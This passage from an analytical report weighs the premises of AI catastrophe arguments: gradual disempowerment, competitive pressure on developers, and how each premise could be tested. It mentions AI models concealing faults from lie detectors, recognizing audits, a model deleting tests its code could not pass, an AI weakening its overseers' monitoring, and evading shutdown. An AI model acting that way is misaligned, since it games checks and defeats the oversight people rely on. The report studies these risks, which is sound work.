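A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut competitors that don't. Later, firms whose managers still review every decision lose to firms whose managers have stopped. People earn less and less from work, and strikes no longer threaten anyone.

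The state then gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of people's wages, so it has less reason to care what citizens want. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that citizens also lose the ability to rebel. Dictators have always had to keep enough people alive and cooperative to work and fight, but a state with capable machines wouldn't have to.

Culture also changes as AI produces more of what people read and watch and becomes a companion to many of them. In the past, a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Once machines do the productive work, an idea could spread even if it was terrible for the people who believed it.

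Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment. In Phase 2, they have to stay in control while AI systems that obey their owners outcompete humans at everything. He adds a premise that the paper doesn't state, which is that owners will increasingly let their AI systems act without supervision because those who supervise closely will lose to those who don't. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misunderstood the paper by assuming that every AI would be controlled by its owner and that the danger had to come from AI systems working together.

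### Whether the owners would lose control too

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, those wages may fall to little more than the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more of them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films and AI companions sold well. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they badly want to keep their power and could ask a truthful AI what was likely to happen.

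Davidson therefore expects a few humans to end up with power. He guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds but everybody still loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Several supporters of the paper, including some of its authors, replied to Davidson that capital is worth something only while the state enforces property rights. If people whose labour is worthless lost their savings, they couldn't go back to work as people can today. The supporters also argued that rich consumers may not control culture, because culture shapes what they want, and that anonymous social media accounts, some run by people with very little money, already influence American politics. Finally, they argued that leaders might accept a bargain that makes them rich for a century and then leaves everything to their AI, and that each leader who accepts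 puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power will keep translating into real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. A commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and a revolution removed James II. On this reading, this history looks more like the traditional AI takeover story than like gradual disempowerment.

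Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He grants that AI aligned with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection wouldn't cause gradual disempowerment. Davidson thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying.

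One exchange about the paper gets closer to the main disagreement. A defender imagined two groups of people, each with its own AI. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected Group A to win and its humans to lose control. A critic answered that Group B's AI could pursue power in the same way and let its humans decide later how to use it. Group B would only have to keep its humans alive, and feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output.

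The critic is right if keeping humans in control uses up resources only once. Suppose the groups start out equal and Group B gives up 10% of its resources. If both then grow at the same rate, Group B keeps 47% of the total forever. But if human control slows Group B every year, so that it grows by 25% a year while Group A grows by 30%, its share falls to 31% after 20 years and 12% after 50. The strong form holds only if human control keeps slowing growth, and its defenders haven't shown that it would if AI reliably represented its owners' interests.

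A slow decline would also give people time to react. Davidson argues that they would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and could use AI to help solve it. Mowshowitz thinks they would struggle to act together. He says that if people can't agree to pause AI development, agreeing not to use AI will be far harder.

### What companies and governments have done

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety promise. Its original 2023 policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what the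 whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry list alone.

The stated reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is very close to the race model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

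But the same policy says this situation "has not yet arisen," so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. The company also had reasons for the change that would apply to a developer without rivals. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) says its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible."

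Competition has sometimes improved safety as well. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic also promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay development until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic keeps that promise, removing its rivals would make it more careful, as the weak form implies.

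Outsiders were more critical. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's promises. On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet racing "to build it first," and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

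The signatories include Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) associates with the movement to speed up AI, so they presumably disagree about how dangerous AI is. The statement also criticizes Anthropic's choices, which makes sense only if the company could have chosen differently. Someone who believes that competition literally forces unsafe deployment should blame the company less.

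In September the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026). The race model predicts this behaviour, since every team in it would prefer that all teams take more care. But executives who had no intention of slowing down might say the same thing, because calling for a slowdown doesn't commit them to one.

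Governments could restrain all the competitors at once. If a law made both teams in the two-team example keep their precautions at 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but none of the three is law.

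A national law wouldn't bind foreign rivals, so talks between the United States and China matter too. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," but Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

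These cases show that competition affects what companies promise and that governments have at least noticed the problem, but they don't show how strong the pressure is. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without OpenAI, and any company that weakens a promise has a reason to blame its rivals. Measuring the pressure would require comparing many companies over many years, for example to see whether developers test a model for less time when a rival is close behind.

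### The case that ordinary restraints are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did. Those companies could do this because other people paid for the accidents, and the races to cut corners ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why inspections, standards and liability shouldn't work for AI.

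Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety can help a company compete. Waymo introduced its self-driving cars cautiously and became the market leader. Uber sold its self-driving unit after a test car killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, perhaps over decades, which leaves time to update the rules. They compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, partly because people living near the stations would be at risk from an accident and objected. Their analysis excludes military AI.

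The AI Futures Project disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the prediction that adoption will be slow and the view that people can control AI safely without aligning it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would also do little to restrain developers' own use of AI, because customers can't refuse to buy a system that isn't on sale. Anthropic's policy says that in the near term, the risk of sabotage by AI will mostly concern systems inside the AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors.

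Liability has a different limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion. Suppose a company of that size takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected cost is $1 trillion to the world but at most $15 billion to the company. So courts can discourage the moderate accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind much better than they can a catastrophe. A gradual takeoff would probably produce more of these accidents first, which strengthens their case.

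### If one careful developer had no rivals

For the deletion test, suppose that a single careful developer builds all advanced AI and nobody else comes close. In the race model the risk falls to zero, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that complete precautions work perfectly. Suppose instead that even complete precautions leave a chance r of disaster. In the two-team example, both teams still choose precautions of 0.5, because r reduces the benefit and the cost of cutting corners in the same proportion. The chance of disaster with two rivals is then

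1 − 0.5 × (1 − r)

| Risk that remains with complete precautions (r) | Two rivals | One careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 95% |

How much competition matters therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander's estimates belong near the top of the table because they depend heavily on how much care companies take. Christiano also worries that nothing forces companies to use what they could learn about alignment. On both views, a careful developer without rivals should be much safer.

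Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the bottom row, because they expect even a careful developer to fail with today's methods. But the table keeps r fixed, and a developer without rivals could spend decades trying to reduce it. A careful developer that believed Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't build superintelligence until it had better methods. So even on their view, removing competition could prevent a catastrophe by removing the main reason to hurry.

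The strong form is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on competition between developers. Even if there were only one developer, its customers would still compete. A bank or army that let AI make its decisions could still outperform one that didn't. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit what its customers could do with AI. Whoever ran the company would then have enormous power over everybody else, which is the outcome Davidson considers much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

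## Turning each premise into predictions

Denying a premise for the sake of argument shows what depends on it, but not whether it is true. To find that out, people have to observe something that would probably turn out differently if the premise were false, and do so before any critical try, while they can still act on the answer.

### The charge that nothing could count against the argument

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. Critics say the AI catastrophe argument fails this test. In the strongest form of their charge, defenders of the argument take misbehavior by AI systems as evidence that alignment is failing, but answer good behavior by saying that a misaligned system would also behave well until it could win. If twenty years pass without a disaster, defenders can say that the critical try hasn't come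 yet. The critics conclude that only the catastrophe itself would settle the question, when it would be too late for anyone to use the answer.

Some people who fear a catastrophe also take this point seriously. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people worried about AI to list the best arguments against their view. One answered that the case for existential risk often relies on many steps of reasoning and vague concepts such as "intelligence", without direct evidence, and that such arguments are often wrong.

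A prediction about the future can depend on claims that people can check today. If a surveyor says that a bridge will collapse within ten years because its cables are rusting, people can inspect the cables now. The premises of the AI argument are about how training works, how companies behave and which mistakes people can correct, all of which researchers can already study. Naming the premise that carries the argument helps them decide what to study. It also makes it harder to change the subject. Someone who has said that everything depends on alignment being hard can't answer good news about alignment by talking about competition without admitting that they have switched arguments.

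Naming a premise doesn't make it possible to test it alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions together. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will be tonight relies on assumptions about the law of gravity, the masses of the other planets and the optics of the telescope. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the astronomer can't tell which from the observation alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

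The same thing happens with AI. Suppose a company trains a model against a lie detector, and somebody predicts that the model will keep telling lies the detector misses. The company searches with a second detector and finds no lies. The training may have made the model honest. But the second detector may have the same blind spot as the first, the model may have recognized the search, or the model may have been too weak to learn concealment that a stronger one would have learned. Anyone who wants to keep the premise can choose one of the last three explanations.

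*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with rival theories, in this case of consciousness, design an experiment together. It points out that an experiment often tests one theory more directly than the others. The other theories may need extra assumptions to yield any prediction, so people have little confidence in those predictions. Most claims about superintelligence have the same problem when researchers test today's models, because they yield a prediction only with a further assumption about how far today's models resemble later ones.

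### Repair and evasion

If people can always save a premise by changing something else, they need a way to tell when this is reasonable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that scientists may protect a central claim by revising the assumptions around it, as long as the revisions lead to new predictions and some of those come true.

In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury was also straying. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Proposing Vulcan was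 still a legitimate repair because people could look for it, but declaring it invisible after the searches failed would have been evasion.

Dropping fast takeoff can also improve the argument by adding a new prediction. Christiano's second route replaces the jump with the claim that training favours systems that seem nice. If that is true, a weak model trained on a check should sometimes learn to pass it while keeping its fault. Bostrom's version gave no particular reason to expect this in weak models, and Cundy and Gleave later observed it with their lie detector. By contrast, the defender who said that any takeoff from a week to ten years is fast enough only broadened the meaning of "fast". That change adds no new prediction and reduces the number of possible observations that would conflict with the argument.

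The idea that AI systems hide their aims is a reasonable explanation for good behaviour if the person who offers it also says how somebody could detect the hiding, or at what level of ability it should begin. It is evasive if they bring it up only after a clean result and would do the same after the next ten. Critics can be evasive too. Someone might say that AI will never deceive people, then that it does so only when told to, and then only in artificial tests. Each revised claim could be correct, but it should come with a prediction about what AI will not do next.

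Readers can much more easily tell whether someone is repairing an argument or evading a failed prediction if that person wrote down beforehand what they expected and which assumption they would give up if they were wrong.

### A prediction for each premise

The table applies this to the premises from the previous four sections. Competition has two rows because its weak and strong forms lead to different predictions. The observations are proposals that the people in the last column haven't agreed to.

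| Premise | Expected if true | Expected if false | Who would have to accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get only one chance, and earlier lessons fail | When developers give AI systems new powers, such as control of money or servers, well-tested safeguards often fail in ways nobody had seen | Most safeguards keep working, and researchers had already seen the failures in weaker systems | Yudkowsky and Soares; Shlegeris |
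| Alignment is hard | Misbehaviour stays about as common in audits that outsiders write after training, however well models do on the developer's own tests | Misbehaviour in these audits falls with each generation | Yudkowsky and Soares; Thorstad |
| Small errors in values are fatal | A model plans with a slightly wrong copy of people's preferences, and people like its plans less and less as it searches harder | People like the plans almost as much as those made with an accurate copy | Yudkowsky; Grace |
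| Training against oversight is dangerous | Researchers plant faults and train on a check, and more capable models conceal a larger share of the faults | The share stays level or falls | Christiano; the developers' safety teams |
| Competition makes developers skip precautions | Developers test a model for less time when a rival is close behind | Testing time depends on the model's risks and not on rivals | Anthropic; Narayanan and Kapoor |
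| Competition displaces people even if AI obeys | Firms that drop human review keep growing faster than similar firms that keep it, even once AI is reliable | Human review costs something at first, and then both kinds of firm grow equally fast | Kulveit; Davidson |

The premise about having one chance is the hardest to test, because nobody has been in the situation it describes. The nearest substitute is to give a system more power in steps and check whether the safeguards hold at each one. Yudkowsky could fairly object that control of a few servers is nothing like the power to defeat humanity. But if safeguards held through twenty such steps, we would need a better reason than we have now to think they would probably fail at the next.

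The concealment row should come first, because other rows depend on it. A fall in misbehaviour in outside audits may mean that alignment is getting easier or that models are getting better at recognizing audits. Researchers can distinguish the two only if they know how often training conceals a fault. They can measure this rate by planting faults themselves, although planted faults may be easier to remove than natural ones.

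Testing value fragility requires agreeing on what counts as a slight error. Yudkowsky would probably want the test to leave out a whole value, such as boredom, while Grace would want it to get every value a little wrong. They could test both kinds of error, and each might be right about one. The tests of competition mostly need ordinary business records, but companies would have to release them.

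Even a clear result might not persuade the people in the last column. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, after working with their opponents, about 34% of researchers said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, though they often came away with a better idea of where it applied. It is therefore more realistic to ask people how much a result would change their view than what would make them abandon it.

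### How much one observation should change

By Bayes' rule, how much an observation should change someone's credence in a premise depends on the ratio of its probability if the premise is true to its probability if the premise is false. Suppose someone has 40% credence that alignment is hard, which is odds of 2 to 3. If they see something three times as likely when alignment is easy as when it is hard, the odds fall to 2 to 9 and their credence falls to 18%. If the observation is instead almost equally likely either way, with a ratio of 0.95, their credence falls only to 39%. They would need about 21 independent observations like this to get down to 18%.

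People who think early evidence gives little information about the critical try are in effect choosing a ratio close to 1. The table compares three tests that a model might pass by behaving well, each with a starting credence of 40% that alignment is hard.

| Kind of test | Chance of a pass if alignment is hard | Chance of a pass if it is easy | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
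| Informative | 20% | 60% | 18% | 57% |
| Nearly uninformative | 47.5% | 50% | 39% | 41% |
| Failures are rare | 94% | 99% | 39% | 80% |

If the behaviour of current AI models reveals little about how more powerful ones will behave, then neither good behaviour nor misbehaviour now is much evidence about the premise. That makes the premise very hard to refute, but its defenders also lose most of the benefit of pointing to present misbehaviour. Yudkowsky did this when Anthropic's Sonnet model deleted tests that its code couldn't pass.

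The last row shows a way around this. A pass there has the same ratio as before, but a failure is six times as likely if alignment is hard, so it raises credence to 80%. It is therefore consistent to ignore good behaviour while taking misbehaviour very seriously. This fits a misaligned system that nearly always behaves well and very occasionally slips. But anyone who reasons this way has to expect slips to be rare, occurring in about 3% of tests on these figures. Cheating on programming tasks is far more common than that, and many people predicted it years ago without thinking alignment was hopeless, so it shouldn't move anyone from 40% to 80%. An AI that secretly weakened its overseers' monitoring tools when this didn't help with its task would be much stronger evidence that alignment is hard.

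The calculation also makes the starting point look more exact than it is. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not chance. In its example, one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Somebody equally unsure about alignment could start with a range of 17% to 67% and apply the calculation to both ends. Passing the informative test would change that range to 6% to 40%, which is still wide but lies entirely below the middle of the old range.

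### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find observations that would matter to both sides. After neither side moved much in the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, the institute recruited 22 people for an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were concerned about AI. The institute found the concerned participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

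The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed the change to the political response to AI, not to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

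The participants and organizers came up with about 250 yes-or-no questions that might be resolved by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organizers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no. The table gives six of the questions. Its figures are group medians, so those in one row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent.

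| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
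| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

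Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technology and demonstrated harm, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median skeptic's view. This fits the superforecasters' ratings of Carlsmith's premises, in which they expected alignment to be fairly hard but doubted that disempowerment would follow. Because the two sides are unsure about different premises, an experiment that settles one side's question may not interest the other.

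Of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues found, the METR question did best at bringing the two sides together. They illustrate it with a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR does not find these abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%, because years of progress would have passed without them. If METR does find them, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic would barely move, so the two would disagree more. Averaging over both outcomes, the organizers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

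Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some concerned participants thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be relieved that somebody had caught the problem in time. One skeptic pointed out that a model might barely have the three abilities and that the finding would lead people to improve their safeguards. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest, because leading models depend on specialized hardware and the job would take a human team of engineers.

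Participants disagreed even more about economic growth. Ten thought that a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. This is Duhem's problem again, and people could have waited decades to see whether the growth occurred before discovering that they disagreed about what it meant.

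The estimates were shaky. The organizers asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant answered 37% after thinking for about ten minutes. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged at least from 6% to 90%. With so few participants, most of the question rankings could also be due to chance.

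### How much of the disagreement was about time

The groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, of a bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

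Many of the skeptics therefore expect something like a very gradual takeoff, with centuries between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. Their reasons include slow progress in robotics, a long tail of tasks that still need people, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems. If they are typical, much of the dispute about catastrophe this century is still about speed, even among people who never mention an intelligence explosion. Observing how quickly capable AI gains real-world power might then distinguish the two sides' views better than another observation about alignment.

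The study's definition of catastrophe also limits its relevance to the arguments in this report. It counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems they can't remove wouldn't count. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to this focus in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), estimating that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Some of the skeptics' confidence may come from the difficulty of killing everyone, but disempowerment doesn't require that.

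### The first answers

Early results haven't shown whether superforecasters or subject experts are more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts that 169 people made in the 2022 tournament, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. If one group had done far better, that might have been some reason to trust its view of 2100, although accuracy over three years is weak evidence of accuracy over eighty.

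One of the collaboration's own 2030 questions also appears to have been answered. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026 that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved it. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, and two organizations that specialize in machine-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. A panel makes the formal decision on the question, but the criteria require only that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting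 an AI system, and the proof seems to meet that condition.

The skeptics, though less worried about AI, had given this a 20% chance, while the concerned group had given it only 10%. The result made headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), but neither group had expected it to matter much to the risk. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be 0.12% with such a proof and 0.1% without one, while the concerned group's would be slightly lower with one. These small differences are reasonable, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century, and a proof is little evidence of what an AI system would do with power or whether people could stop it.
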